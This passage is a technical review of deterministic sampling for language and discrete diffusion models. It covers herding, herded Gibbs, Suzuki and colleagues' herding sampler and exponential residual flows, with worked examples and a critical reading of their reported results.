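The second part shows that the weights stay bounded. Their sum, W, never changes, because each step adds probabilities that sum to 1 and then subtracts 1. With K options, the highest score is at least the average score, (W + 1)/K, so the chosen option's new weight is at least (W + 1)/K − 1. The other weights never fall. So no weight can drop below (W + 1)/K − 1 or the lowest starting weight, whichever is lower. Since the sum is fixed, no weight can rise without limit either.

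With two options and zero starting weights, herding's weights stay between −½ and ½, so the error in A's frequency after T choices is at most 1/(2T). For random draws, the typical error (one standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)/T), where p is A's probability. At p = 0.6, that is 4.9 percentage points after 100 draws and 0.49 after 10,000, while herding's error is at most 0.5 and 0.005 points. *Statistical Inference using Weak Chaos and Infinite Memory* (Welling and Chen, 2010) compared the two methods on 100 options with randomly chosen probabilities, and herding's average error fell much faster over 1,000 choices.

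The guarantee is weaker for a large vocabulary. If the weights start at zero, no token's count can exceed the sum of its probabilities by 1 or more, but the proof allows shortfalls that grow with the number of options. For 50,000 tokens, the limit on a token's shortfall is nearly 50,000, which is too high to constrain a text of 1,000 tokens. The theorem also uses the probabilities the model gave as herding produced the text. If an odd choice makes the text unusual, herding then matches the model's probabilities for continuing that unusual text.

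Welling's original proof that the weights stay bounded had a gap, which Chen and Welling closed. They also showed that herding doesn't need to find the best option every time, which matters when there are too many options to search. For fixed target averages, an older result, the perceptron cycling theorem, guarantees that the weights stay bounded under a looser condition. When herding chooses among tokens, the condition is that the chosen token's weight must be at least the average of all the weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its token's probability.

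### Varied but orderly sequences

Herding can go on forever without repeating itself. If A's probability is irrational, the weights never return exactly to an earlier value. Chen and Welling give the example of 0.618…, the golden ratio minus 1. From a suitable starting weight, herding produces

A B A A B A B A A B A A B …

Mathematicians call this the rabbit sequence. The same sequence results from starting with one letter and repeatedly replacing every A with AB and every B with A. Although it never settles into a cycle, it has no runs of two Bs or three As. In random draws with the same probability, three consecutive choices are all A 24% of the time.

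Welling and Chen proved that with two options and an irrational probability, herding can produce only T + 1 different sequences of length T, the minimum for any sequence that never becomes periodic. A choice among the 101 sequences of length 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, compared with about 96 bits for 100 random draws. With K weights and fixed probabilities, the number of possible sequences grows no faster than about T^K, while the number for random draws grows exponentially. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T^K is larger than the number of possible texts of any ordinary length, so this limit doesn't rule out variety in a language model.

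Researchers call this behaviour weak chaos. In full chaos, two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially. Under herding, two nearby sets of weights stay exactly the same distance apart as long as they lead to the same choices, because each step moves both by the same amount. They separate only when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two choices, and then abruptly.

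Suzuki and colleagues describe their rule as a many-option extension of error diffusion, a printing method that reproduces shades of grey with black dots on white paper. To print a row of pixels in 40% grey, the simplest version rounds the first pixel to white and adds the missing 0.4 to the next pixel's target, which becomes 0.8. It rounds that pixel to black, which is 0.2 too dark, so it lowers the third pixel's target from 0.4 to 0.2. The first five pixels are white, black, white, black and white, the same pattern as A B A B A. Error diffusion works because the eye blends neighbouring dots into grey, but readers don't blend neighbouring words, so matching the average isn't enough for text.

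Even when the goal is to match averages, herding guarantees only the averages it is given as targets. Many distributions can share the same averages, and statisticians often prefer the one with the highest entropy. Chen and Welling report that herding's samples usually have somewhat lower entropy than that distribution, and that nobody had found a principled way to raise it. The difference isn't always visible. In one test, each sample was a 100 × 100 grid of magnets pointing up or down, and the targets covered only single magnets and neighbouring pairs. The herded grids looked like those from a random sampler, and their cluster sizes followed almost the same distribution.

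Yamashita, Suzuki and Aihara (2021), in *Entropic Herding*, added entropy to the objective. Their method selects a whole probability distribution at each step instead of a single case. It averages these distributions into a mixture p, and chooses each new one to reduce

½ Σₐ Λₐ (ηₐ(p) − φ̄ₐ)² − H(p)

Here ηₐ(p) is the average of feature a under p, Λₐ sets how strictly that average must match its target, and H(p) is the entropy. The user can then draw random samples from the mixture, so the final step is not deterministic. The method is useful for someone who has only averages and needs a distribution, but a language model already provides a distribution for each token.

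### Herded Gibbs

In a language model, each token's probabilities depend on the text before it. *Herded Gibbs Sampling* (Chen, Bornn and colleagues, 2016) addresses a similar problem by giving each context its own weights. Gibbs sampling is a standard method for problems with many linked variables. It visits the variables in turn and redraws each one at random, with probabilities that depend on the current values of the variables linked to it. Herded Gibbs replaces the random draw with a herding step and keeps a separate weight for every combination of the linked variables' values. A yes-or-no variable linked to four other yes-or-no variables needs 2⁴ = 16 weights, and each visit updates only the weight for the current combination.

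Whether herded Gibbs reproduces the joint distribution (the probabilities of all the variables' values together) depends on how the variables are linked. Chen and colleagues proved that it does for independent variables if their probabilities and the number 1 are rationally independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them with rational weights equals zero unless every weight is zero. Two fair coins violate this condition. Each coin alternates between heads and tails, so it lands heads exactly half the time, but the two coins either always match or never do, so two of the four possible pairs never occur.

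If every variable is linked to every other, the joint distribution converges under mild conditions, even with probabilities like those of the coins. The error shrinks as 1/T after an initial period that grows with the logarithm of T. But the error bound contains a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables and a smallest conditional probability of 0.1, this constant exceeds 10²⁰. Chen and colleagues consider exponential growth unavoidable for any sampler that must reproduce a joint distribution over so many states.

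Herded Gibbs has no general guarantee of converging to the right distribution when only some of the variables are linked. Chen and colleagues give an example with four variables and two missing links in which it doesn't. A variable's weights don't depend on variables it isn't directly linked to, so a regular pattern in its choices can synchronize with changes in one of those variables and create a correlation that shouldn't exist.

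Herded Gibbs still beat ordinary Gibbs sampling at removing noise from images and at finding names in text, a labelling task that involves no text generation. In an earlier version of the paper, Bornn, Chen and colleagues (2013) also tested a variant that saves memory by sharing a weight between contexts that lead to the same probabilities. On noisier images, this variant did significantly better than mean field, a standard approximation.

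### Whole sequences from one set of weights

A left-to-right generator could instead use a single set of weights for the entire text. For a fair coin, this produces the alternation described earlier. Suppose the two starting weights are random numbers between 0 and 1. The option with the larger weight comes first. Its weight then falls by ½ and the other's rises by ½, which puts the other ahead because the starting weights differed by less than 1. The second choice restores the original weights, so the cycle repeats. Chance decides only which option comes first, so a sequence of any length has one bit of diversity, compared with 100 bits for a hundred random flips.

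The toy model from earlier shows what happens when the probabilities depend on context. Its first token is A with probability 0.6, and its second is A with probability 0.55 after A and 0.9 after B. Only the difference between the starting weights, D = w_A − w_B, affects the choices. D lies between −1 and 1. For any d between 0 and 1, the chance that D exceeds d is (1 − d)²/2, and by symmetry so is the chance that D is below −d.

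- **First token:** herding chooses A if D + 0.6 − 0.4 > 0, which means D > −0.2. The probability is 1 − 0.8²/2 = 0.68.
- **Second token after A:** the first choice lowered A's weight by 0.4 and raised B's by 0.4, so the difference is now D − 0.8. Herding chooses A again if D − 0.8 + 0.55 − 0.45 > 0, which means D > 0.7. This has probability 0.3²/2 = 0.045, which leaves 0.68 − 0.045 = 0.635 for AB.
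- **Second token after B:** the difference is now D + 1.2. Herding chooses A if D + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.1 > 0, which is always true. BA therefore has probability 0.32, and BB never occurs.

The last column of the table below uses a different random start, in which D is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1.

| Output | Model's probability | Herding, weights between 0 and 1 | Herding, uniform D |
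|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.33 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| AB | 0.27 | 0.635 | 0.45 |
| BA | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| BB | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

AB comes up more than twice as often as it should, and AA about a seventh as often. After a first A, herding chooses a second A only 6.6% of the time, although the model gives it a probability of 55%. Changing the start doesn't solve the problem. With uniform D, the first token is A exactly 60% of the time, but the probabilities of complete outputs are still badly wrong.

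This happens because each context occurs only once in a text. Choosing A first gives A more than its share and B less. If the same context came up again, choosing B would correct the imbalance. But the next choice comes in a new context with its own probabilities, and herding makes the correction there.

Suppose a model is completing "The doctor said … would call when … got home", with all weights starting at zero. In the first gap, it gives "he" a probability of 0.52 and "she" 0.48, so herding chooses "he". The weights are now −0.48 for "he" and 0.48 for "she", and the near-certain words in between leave them almost unchanged. In the second gap, the model gives "he" 0.95 and "she" 0.05, since the sentence is probably still about the doctor. Adding the weights to these probabilities gives scores of 0.47 for "he" and 0.53 for "she", so herding chooses "she" even though the model gave it a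 5% chance.

The same mechanism could help with the repetitive loops in which greedy decoding gets stuck. Suppose that at one point in a loop, the model gives the repeated token a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1 on every pass. The gap between their scores narrows by 0.2 each time, so herding switches to the alternative by the sixth pass. If the model gives the repeated token 0.99, the switch takes about 50 passes. Herding could therefore escape some loops without randomness, but it would do so by discouraging every recently used token, including those that ought to recur.

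### Separate weights for every context

Herding can reproduce the toy model's probabilities for complete outputs if each context keeps its own weights from one output to the next. When all the weights start at zero, the first ten outputs are three AA, three AB, four BA and no BB. The model's probabilities give expected counts of 3.3, 2.7, 3.6 and 0.4, so no set of ten outputs could match them more closely. However many outputs herding produces, the count of each possible output stays within 1 of its expected value. Herding therefore achieves sequence fidelity, and its output frequencies converge to the model's probabilities faster than those of random sampling.

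Contexts rarely recur in real text. Two long answers to the same question usually diverge early, and from then on nearly every context is new. If a new context starts with zero weights, the scores equal the probabilities, so herding chooses the most probable token, as in greedy decoding. If it starts with random weights, each token depends on fresh random numbers, so the process is no longer deterministic. Using one set of weights for the whole text avoids both outcomes but applies corrections meant for one context in others. Contexts with similar probabilities could share weights, as in the memory-saving version of herded Gibbs, but a correction for one may still be wrong for another.

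Random starting weights also cause a problem when the vocabulary is large. The customer-support agent from earlier had four plausible tokens, with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. If we add 50,000 tokens with almost no probability and give every token a random starting weight between 0 and 1, the highest weight among the implausible tokens will be very close to 1. A plausible token can then be chosen first only if its starting weight and probability add up to about 1 or more. The chance that none of the four reaches that total is 0.363 × 0.798 × 0.858 × 0.981, or 24%, so the first token would be nonsense in about a quarter of runs. Chen and colleagues' herded Gibbs avoids this for yes-or-no variables by restricting the starting weight to a range that depends on the probability, so herding never chooses an impossible value.

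### Uses in text generation

No published work appears to use herding to choose tokens in a left-to-right language model. Welling generated artificial documents with herding from newsgroup posts in 2009, but each was only an unordered list of the words it contained. The closest recent method is *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), which coordinates the numbers used for inverse-CDF sampling across several outputs. This makes the outputs more spread out as a group, while each individual output still follows the model's probabilities exactly. Unlike herding, it doesn't keep a record of past choices.

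Suzuki and colleagues use herding in a discrete diffusion model with uniform corruption, where conditions are more favourable. Each position has its own weights, and the sampler revisits it at every step, up to 1,024 times in their tests. The sampler can therefore correct an imbalance where it arose, although the surrounding text may have changed by then. Random starting weights also do less harm, because later steps can replace an early mistake. *Systematic Hazard Sampling* (2026) removes less of the randomness from this kind of model. It coordinates when each position changes but keeps the probability of a change at each step the same, and it still draws the new token at random.

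## What happened when herding replaced Gumbel-max sampling in discrete diffusion models?

### One set of weights for each position

Image generators that treat pixel brightness as continuous often remove noise with a deterministic rule, which lets them use fewer steps. Suzuki and colleagues wanted an equivalent for discrete tokens. If a fixed rule depends only on the current draft, two drafts that become identical stay identical, so variety can only shrink. Herding avoids this because identical drafts can carry different weights, which lead to different next drafts.

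In their sampler, every position has its own weight for every token in the vocabulary. Generation runs as follows:

1. Put a random token in every position and set every weight to a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network on the whole draft. Its prediction of the clean text, combined with the known rate of corruption, gives each position a probability for every token in the next, slightly cleaner draft.
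3. Add these probabilities to the position's weights.
4. Choose the token with the highest total, but keep the current token unless another beats it by at least a margin δ.
5. Subtract 1 from the chosen token's weight and go back to step 2.

Herding uses random numbers only to set its starting weights. A 128-token text with a vocabulary of 30,522 needs 3.9 million of them, whereas Gumbel-max sampling draws that many numbers at every denoising step. The starting weights range from 0 to 1, as if herding had already run for a long time on pure noise, where each of the K tokens has probability 1/K. Each weight would then rise by 1/K per step and drop by 1 once every K steps, so all the weights would lie within an interval of length 1. The network needs no retraining, and the change to existing code takes about 20 lines.

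Uniform diffusion suits herding better than left-to-right or standard masked generation because it makes a new choice for every position at every step. Most of these choices keep the current token, though. For a public model trained on news text, *Systematic Hazard Sampling* found that the probabilities of a change summed to about five per position over 128 steps. Herding therefore has far fewer real decisions to average over than the number of steps suggests.

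### Why the sampler needs a margin

Without a margin, herding can switch tokens much more often than the model's probabilities imply. Suppose tokens A and B both fit at some position, and the model gives a probability of 0.99 to keeping the current token and 0.01 to switching. A is in place with a weight of 0, and B has a weight of 0.985.

| Step | Current token | Scores (A, B) | Choice | New weights (A, B) |
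|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.990, 0.995 | B | 0.990, −0.005 |
| 2 | B | 1.000, 0.985 | A | 0.000, 0.985 |

After two steps the weights are back where they started, so the token at this position changes at every step. Random sampling would change it about once in 100 steps. Suzuki and colleagues call this rapid switching "chattering" and introduced the margin to reduce it. In this example, a margin of 0.1 makes the token change every 10 steps, and a margin of 1 makes it change every 100 steps, which matches the model's rate. The margins in their main tests ranged from 0.0005 to 0.2.

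Suzuki and colleagues tested different margins on text8, a collection of Wikipedia text split into single characters. With no margin, herding had the lowest generative perplexity and the lowest entropy. Larger margins moved both towards the values for random sampling. The margin therefore works somewhat like temperature, since raising it makes the text more varied but less predictable. Suzuki and colleagues have no rule for setting the margin and expect the best value to depend on the model, the data, the vocabulary and the number of steps.

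### Results on text

For text and images, Suzuki and colleagues used UDLM, a uniform diffusion model published by another group in 2025, and changed only the sampler. The text8 version has 92.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 35 symbols, and generates 256 characters at a time. Random sampling had a generative perplexity of 459.53 with 1,024 steps, while herding reached 79.16 with 256. With 1,024 steps and no margin, herding's perplexity was up to ten times lower than random sampling's.

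The main experiment on text used LM1B, a collection of sentences from news articles. The model had 139 million parameters, and the researchers generated 1,024 texts of 128 tokens with each method.

| Steps | Method | Generative perplexity | Entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Random sampling | 98.33 | 6.81 | 0.369 |
| 128 | Herding | 60.39 | 6.34 | 0.473 |
| 1,024 | Random sampling | 98.75 | 6.83 | 0.424 |
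| 1,024 | Herding | 46.71 | 6.30 | 0.648 |

These entropy figures must be calculated from all the texts pooled together, because the entropy within one 128-token text can't exceed log 128, or 4.85 nats. At 1,024 steps, the drop from 6.83 to 6.30 is like going from about 925 equally common tokens to about 545. That is a 41% reduction in the effective vocabulary, though Suzuki and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

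The paper prints eight texts from each method. The randomly sampled texts contain many garbled names and invented words, such as "histoxipturably". The herded texts use almost only ordinary words, though some phrases are odd, such as "the doctrine of the doctrine of the faith". Eight texts per method are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that some of the variety lost with herding was nonsense.

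With random sampling, Suzuki and colleagues' retrained copy of UDLM scored a perplexity of 98.75 at 1,024 steps, worse than the 78.22 reported by the group that created UDLM. Herding's perplexity was 53% lower than the retrained copy's score and 40% lower than the published one. The 53% is the cleaner measurement because both of its scores come from the same network, but a network that makes more mistakes may also leave more of them for a better sampler to fix.

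Herding's score was also below the 67.46 published for a left-to-right model. The comparison omits that model's entropy and MAUVE, so it cannot show whether the herded text was better or just more predictable.

An earlier version of the paper reports the same test on a public UDLM checkpoint, a pretrained copy of the network. Its perplexity under random sampling was even worse, at 180.15. Herding lowered perplexity to 74.95 and entropy from 6.88 to 6.31, so the pattern appeared in two separately trained networks.

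### Images and travelling-salesman routes

The image test used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. The model treats each colour value as one of 256 unordered categories, which represents brightness poorly, so Suzuki and colleagues intended this experiment only to show the effect of the sampler. They generated 50,000 images per setting. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images as an image-recognition network represents them, and lower is better. Inception score (IS) is higher when images are individually recognisable and collectively varied.

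| Model | Steps | FID, random | FID, herding | IS, random | IS, herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 1,000 | 32.64 | 26.39 | 6.97 | 7.40 |
| Given a class label | 1,024 | 24.94 | 19.20 | 7.41 | 7.79 |
| Given a class label | 128 | 29.19 | 23.95 | 7.18 | 7.51 |

With 128 steps, herding did slightly better than random sampling with 1,024. The baselines here closely match the published ones, so the doubt about the LM1B baseline doesn't apply.

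The researchers also tested DIFUSCO, a diffusion model for finding short routes in the travelling-salesman problem, where a route must visit every city once and return to the start. Each possible link between two cities is a variable with two values, in the route or out of it. The table shows how much longer the average route was than the best known one, first with random sampling and then with herding. The 2-opt method replaces pairs of links in a finished route whenever that makes it shorter.

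| Procedure | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 50 steps | 10.24% → 9.14% | 10.80% → 12.21% | 35.82% → 29.82% |
| One run, then 2-opt | 1.63% → 1.12% | 1.91% → 2.01% | 3.01% → 2.13% |
| 16 runs of 10 steps | 3.69% → 3.19% | 6.80% → 7.16% | 31.86% → 28.58% |
| 16 runs, then 2-opt | 0.66% → 0.52% | 1.13% → 1.11% | 3.08% → 2.49% |

Herding did better in nine of the twelve comparisons. It did worse in three, all on 1,000-city problems, by at most 1.4 percentage points. It isn't clear why herding would help with 500 and 10,000 cities but not with 1,000. The margin setting was 0.2 throughout, and a different value might have suited the 1,000-city problems. The results have no error bars, so the smallest differences could be noise.

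Route length is a useful check because, unlike generative perplexity, it doesn't directly reward predictable output. But the task needs only one good route, so a sampler that sharpened the distribution could also do well on it.

### Does herding follow the probabilities more faithfully?

Suzuki and colleagues attribute the gains to herding following the probabilities of the denoising process more faithfully than random draws do. As evidence, they point out that using more steps on LM1B improved perplexity from 60.39 to 46.71 with herding but did not improve it with random sampling.

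The proof covers only average fidelity, which here concerns the share of steps that each token occupies at a position. It doesn't cover which token is there at the end, although a reader sees only the final draft. In the flipping example, the position changes 100 times as often as the model's probabilities imply, yet the example satisfies the theorem perfectly because each token has an average probability of 0.5 and occupies half the steps.

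Random sampling already follows the probabilities of each denoising step, apart from rounding errors. If herding produced each complete text as often as random sampling does, the two methods' perplexity, entropy and MAUVE scores would match, apart from chance variation. The scores differ greatly, so herding must have changed the distribution of outputs. This change may be an improvement, since the network's probabilities contain errors, but it doesn't make the outputs more faithful to the model.

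Random sampling with a limited number of steps only approximates the ideal denoising process, but the approximation should already be good with 1,024 steps for 128 tokens. Random sampling's perplexity also barely changed between 128 and 1,024 steps. Herding might come closer to the ideal, but there is probably little room for improvement.

*An ODE-based Sampler for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that also uses randomness only at the start. The paper proves that, with exact probabilities and no approximation of time, the sampler's drafts have the same distribution at every moment as those of random sampling. In practice, the two methods produced text of about the same quality, and their curves of perplexity against entropy largely overlapped. Removing the random draws didn't improve the text when the distribution stayed the same.

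The improvement with more steps is also weak evidence, because Suzuki and colleagues changed the margin along with the number of steps, from 0.005 at 128 steps to 0.0005 at 1,024. Perplexity can also fall with more steps because the sampler is sharpening the distribution, as happened with the 32-bit noise fault.

### How herding could sharpen the output

Herding may sharpen the distribution through its update rule, but this is an inference that no published experiment has tested. Until herding first chooses a token at a position, that token's weight is its starting weight plus all the probability it has received there. Herding can't choose the token until this weight is the highest at that position.

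In the LM1B test, a token needs a high weight before herding can choose it. Herding runs for 1,024 steps, so it can choose at most 1,024 different tokens at a position. At any step, at least one of the 1,025 tokens with the highest starting weights has not yet been chosen, and the lowest starting weight in that group is about 0.97. A token that starts at 0.5 must therefore accumulate a probability of about 0.47 before it can appear, whereas under random sampling any token can appear at any step.

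This excludes most unlikely tokens from any one run, but different tokens start with high scores in different runs. If a token accumulates a total probability of 0.01, random sampling would choose it in about 1% of runs. Herding could choose it in up to 4% of runs if the top score stays near 0.97, but never if likelier tokens have pushed the top score above 1.01. The exclusion sharpens the output across many runs only if such high top scores are common.

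A large probability in one step can give a token the lead. For example, a token that is 0.1 behind leads by 0.2 after the model gives it a probability of 0.3. Suppose this happens with 50 steps left, and the model then gives the token a probability of 0.999 at each step and a single rival 0.001. Random sampling would switch to the rival in about 5% of runs. Under herding, the lead shrinks by 0.002 per step and is still 0.1 at the end, so the rival never appears. With an initial lead of 0.05, the switch would be certain. If large leads are more common than small ones late in the process, herding removes many late switches to unlikely tokens, which would lower both perplexity and entropy.

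Extra revisions could also explain part of the gain. *Systematic Hazard Sampling* compared how often each position changed under random sampling with the number of changes the model's probabilities implied. The final tokens were harder for GPT-2 Large to predict in positions that had changed too few times. Tokens in positions that had changed too often were usually slightly easier to predict than average for similar positions. Herding without a margin switches often, so it may give the network more chances to replace a bad token. That would fit the text8 results, where removing the margin produced the lowest perplexity, but the experiments don't report how many changes herding made.

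### The missing temperature test

Neither version of the paper compares herding with random sampling at a lower temperature. The closest evidence comes from *Systematic Hazard Sampling*, which tested its more regular timing of changes on the same public UDLM checkpoint with the same entropy measure. It also tested lower temperatures, but on GIDD, a different diffusion model.

| Model | Change to the sampler | Entropy | Generative perplexity | Fall in perplexity |
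|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDLM, retrained | Herding | 6.83 → 6.30 | 98.75 → 46.71 | 53% |
| UDLM, public | Herding | 6.88 → 6.31 | 180.15 → 74.95 | 58% |
| UDLM, public | Regular timing | 6.89 → 6.82 | 181.6 → 167.2 | 8% |
| GIDD | Temperature 0.9 | 7.35 → 6.85 | 111.63 → 40.57 | 64% |

Regular timing produced only a small part of herding's gain on the public checkpoint, so most of the gain probably comes from how herding chooses tokens. On GIDD, lowering the temperature of the random draws to 0.9 reduced perplexity by more than herding did on UDLM, with a slightly smaller loss of entropy. Ordinary sharpening can therefore have as large an effect as herding. This doesn't prove that sharpening caused herding's gain, because GIDD was trained on different data and tested on 512-token texts with 128 steps.

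Unlike herding, the regular-timing method was compared with random sampling at the same entropy. On GIDD it scored 84.8, and random sampling at a lower temperature scored about 85.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The method's improvement at that setting was no larger than slightly lowering the temperature would have given.

Applying the same test to herding would mean plotting UDLM's results at several temperatures beside those for several margins. If herding's texts had lower perplexity at every level of entropy, they would be closer to the second model's distribution, under the assumptions of Pynadath and colleagues.

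### What MAUVE and the images add

The rise in MAUVE from 0.424 to 0.648 is the best evidence that herding did more than make the text predictable. MAUVE should fall if a sampler keeps producing similar outputs, and it did fall when Tang and colleagues sharpened a sampler's probabilities. But they used exact probabilities, which had no network errors for sharpening to remove.

A trained network can produce too much variety. *Systematic Hazard Sampling* found that 16.8% of the words in GIDD's randomly sampled texts were distinct, compared with 14.8% in real text of similar length. Regular timing reduced this to 15.3% and raised MAUVE from 0.381 to 0.536. Between 88 and 90% of the words lost from the vocabulary never occurred in the reference texts. Reducing variety brought the texts as a whole closer to human writing because much of the original variety was noise.

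Herding's higher MAUVE is therefore compatible with moderate sharpening, but it is evidence against a severe collapse in which most outputs look alike. The image results are also evidence against such a collapse, since a narrow range of images would normally worsen FID. A random sampler at a well-chosen temperature might have improved the image scores as well, but the paper doesn't test that either.

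Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the herding experiments. *Systematic Hazard Sampling* cites the method without running it, and Gourevitch and colleagues tested their sampler against ancestral sampling but not against herding. Suzuki and colleagues suggest extending herding to masked models that can mask a token again after filling it in, so that the sampler could choose a token for each position more than once. They also propose changing the size of the starting weights, or giving some steps more influence than others on the running totals.

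## How else can randomness be removed from discrete diffusion, and does noise correct errors?

### Why the starting numbers must be continuous

A rule that computes each draft from the previous draft alone can't reproduce most distributions over texts. A masked model always starts from the same row of masks, so such a rule would write the same text every time. A uniform model with two tokens and two positions has four starting texts, each with probability 1/4. The rule sends each of them to a single output, so every output's probability is a multiple of 1/4, and the rule can't produce the toy model's probabilities of 0.33, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.04. Gourevitch and colleagues state that, in general, a deterministic map on a finite set can move probability around but can't split it. To reproduce the model's distribution, a deterministic sampler therefore has to carry a continuous quantity along with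 the draft, because only a continuous quantity can be divided in any proportion.

Image generators that treat brightness as continuous don't have this problem. Their starting noise is already a list of real numbers, and a smooth map can stretch or squeeze a bell curve into another shape without ever splitting a point. The best-known deterministic sampler of this kind is DDIM, from 2020. *DIA* (2025) gives its update, which in slightly shortened form is

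xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ × x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − σ²) × ε̂ + σz

Here x̂₀ is the network's estimate of the clean image, ε̂ is its estimate of the noise, ᾱ measures how much of the image has emerged, and z is fresh random noise. Setting σ to 0 removes the last term and makes the sampler deterministic. As the steps shrink, the update approaches a differential equation called the probability-flow ODE. It moves each starting point along a fixed path, yet the images at each moment have the same distribution as under random sampling. *Forward-Value Discretization* (2026) reports that random samplers need far more steps than deterministic ones to converge, although in its example images the deterministic samplers rendered some details less clearly.

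### Exponential residual flows

In October 2026, Gourevitch and colleagues published an equivalent for discrete tokens, called the exponential residual flow. It gives every position one clock for each token in the vocabulary, and the clocks provide the continuous quantity that the draft lacks.

1. Fill every position with a mask or a random token. Set each clock to a random value from the exponential distribution, for which the chance of a value above x is e⁻ˣ.
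2. Run the network. Its predictions determine the rate at which random sampling would switch each position to each other token.
3. Run those tokens' clocks down at those rates. Meanwhile, refill the clock of the token already in place, at the rate at which the corruption process would replace that token.
4. When a clock reaches zero, put its token in that position. The new token's clock begins to refill, and the old token's clock begins to run down from whatever level it had reached.
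5. Repeat until the text is clean.

A text of 1,024 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 51 million clocks, but the sampler draws no random numbers after setting them.

With a single masked position and fixed predictions, the method reduces to Gumbel-max sampling. Each token's clock starts at Eⱼ and runs down at a common speed multiplied by the token's probability pⱼ, so the first clock to reach zero has the smallest Eⱼ/pⱼ. The same token has the largest log pⱼ − log Eⱼ, where −log Eⱼ follows the Gumbel distribution. In the earlier worked draw, the random numbers 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B correspond to starting values of 1.204 and 0.357. Dividing these by the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gives 2.01 and 0.89, so B wins, as before. The clock also determines when B appears, which is once the noise has fallen to e⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or 41%, of its initial level.

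Gourevitch and colleagues mention another 2026 method that draws Gumbel noise once and reuses it at every step, and they warn that it may drift away from the right distribution. Suppose a model gives a switch from A to B a probability of 0.01 at each of 100 steps. Random sampling makes the switch at some point in 63% of runs. With reused noise, B is either chosen at the first step or never chosen, so the switch happens in only 1% of runs. A clock instead runs down by the switch probability at each step. After 100 steps B's clock has run down by about 1, and the chance that it started below 1 is 63%, the same as with random sampling.

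Herding also accumulates each token's probability until the token is selected. But herding selects the token with the largest total, whereas here each token has its own random threshold, and drawing these thresholds from an exponential distribution makes the token frequencies correct.

The refilling replaces a random draw in much older methods. Gillespie's algorithm, which chemists have used since the 1970s to simulate reactions, draws new clocks after every event. A later version can keep every clock that hasn't run out, because exponential clocks have no memory and the amount left on one has the same distribution as a new clock. Only the clock that reached zero has to be redrawn, and refilling it by a fixed rule instead removes the remaining randomness.

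### What the theorem preserves

Gourevitch and colleagues prove that the whole draft, not just each position, has the same distribution at every moment as under random sampling. If the switching rates are exact and time is continuous, the final draft therefore has sequence fidelity, which the herding theorem does not provide. The clocks also remain independent exponential variables, unrelated to the draft.

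The theorem doesn't cover the path, meaning how a draft at one moment relates to the drafts before and after it. Under the new method, a token that stayed at a position only briefly is more likely to return soon after leaving, whereas under random sampling the length of its stay has no effect. This happens because a token's clock is at zero when the token arrives. If another token soon replaces it, the clock has had little time to refill and soon runs out again. Readers see only the final text, so this matters little to them. In a masked model the difference disappears, since a filled position never changes again.

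In practice, the sampler can't run the network continuously, so it holds the network's predictions fixed between runs and updates all positions independently. This causes the same kind of error as ordinary parallel sampling, which produced BB three times too often in the toy model.

The tests against ancestral sampling, in which text quality was about equal, included DiffusionGemma, Google's uniform diffusion model with 26 billion parameters. It answered 140 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and scored 57.4% with ancestral sampling and 56.7% with the exponential residual flow, using 48 steps for each. The uncertainty is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

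### Teaching a faster model

The clearer benefit came from distillation, in which a student model learns to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. Consistency distillation takes two drafts from the same run of the teacher and trains the student to predict the same final text from both. If the teacher's sampler is random, one draft can lead to many final texts, so the student has no single correct target. The exponential residual flow avoids this problem because the student receives the draft and its clocks as input, and together they determine the final text.

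Gourevitch and colleagues trained student models on grade-school math problems with solutions written as Python programs. Among uniform models, their student was twice as accurate as the best rival student at 2 and 4 steps and remained more accurate at 8 and 16. By 32 steps, its accuracy was close to the teacher's. On web text, it had lower generative perplexity than the other students at equal entropy. Among masked models, however, their method roughly matched the second-best rival on both tasks.

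The trained student isn't deterministic, because it draws new clocks after every step. Determinism helped during training by giving each draft a definite target.

### Choosing the times of change in advance

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Sampling via Discrete Non-Markov Diffusion Models with Predetermined Transition Time*, removed a different part of the randomness. Their method, DNDM, changes the imagined corruption process so that each position turns from a real token into noise once and then keeps that noise token, instead of repeatedly receiving new noise. If αₜ is the probability that a token is still intact at step t, the probability that it turns to noise at exactly step t is αₜ₋₁ − αₜ.

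The sampler draws these times for all positions before it starts. It then works backwards, changing each position only at its own time. At any step where no position is due to change, the sampler leaves the draft unchanged and doesn't run the network. For a 30-token sentence and 1,000 equally likely steps, the times fall on an average of 29.6 different steps, so the network runs about 30 times instead of 1,000. With 50 steps, it runs about 23 times. Chen and colleagues report that sampling was about 30 times faster at 1,000 steps and 3 times faster at 50, with no loss of quality. The saving is smaller for longer texts, as 1,024 tokens over 1,024 steps would still need about 647 runs.

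The paper describes the process as fully derandomised, which is true only if the clean text is known. In the published algorithm, the sampler still draws each new token at random from the network's predictions, so DNDM fixes the time at which each position changes but not the new token. The altered process gives a partly corrupted text the same probability as before, so an existing network works without retraining. However, each position changes only once, so a uniform model can no longer revise a token, and that ability was the reason herding suited such models.

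### Taking the most probable token

The most direct way to remove the remaining randomness is to take the most probable token at every update. Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, using a uniform model that carries a set of continuous weights alongside each token. The sampler normally makes two random draws at each step, one for the token and one for the weights. The table shows results with 1,024 steps, with each sampler at the temperature that brought the entropy of its output closest to that of real web text, 5.44.

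| What the sampler draws at random | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and weights | 56.2 | 5.43 |
| Tokens only | 60.7 | 5.46 |
| Weights only | 694.8 | 4.79 |
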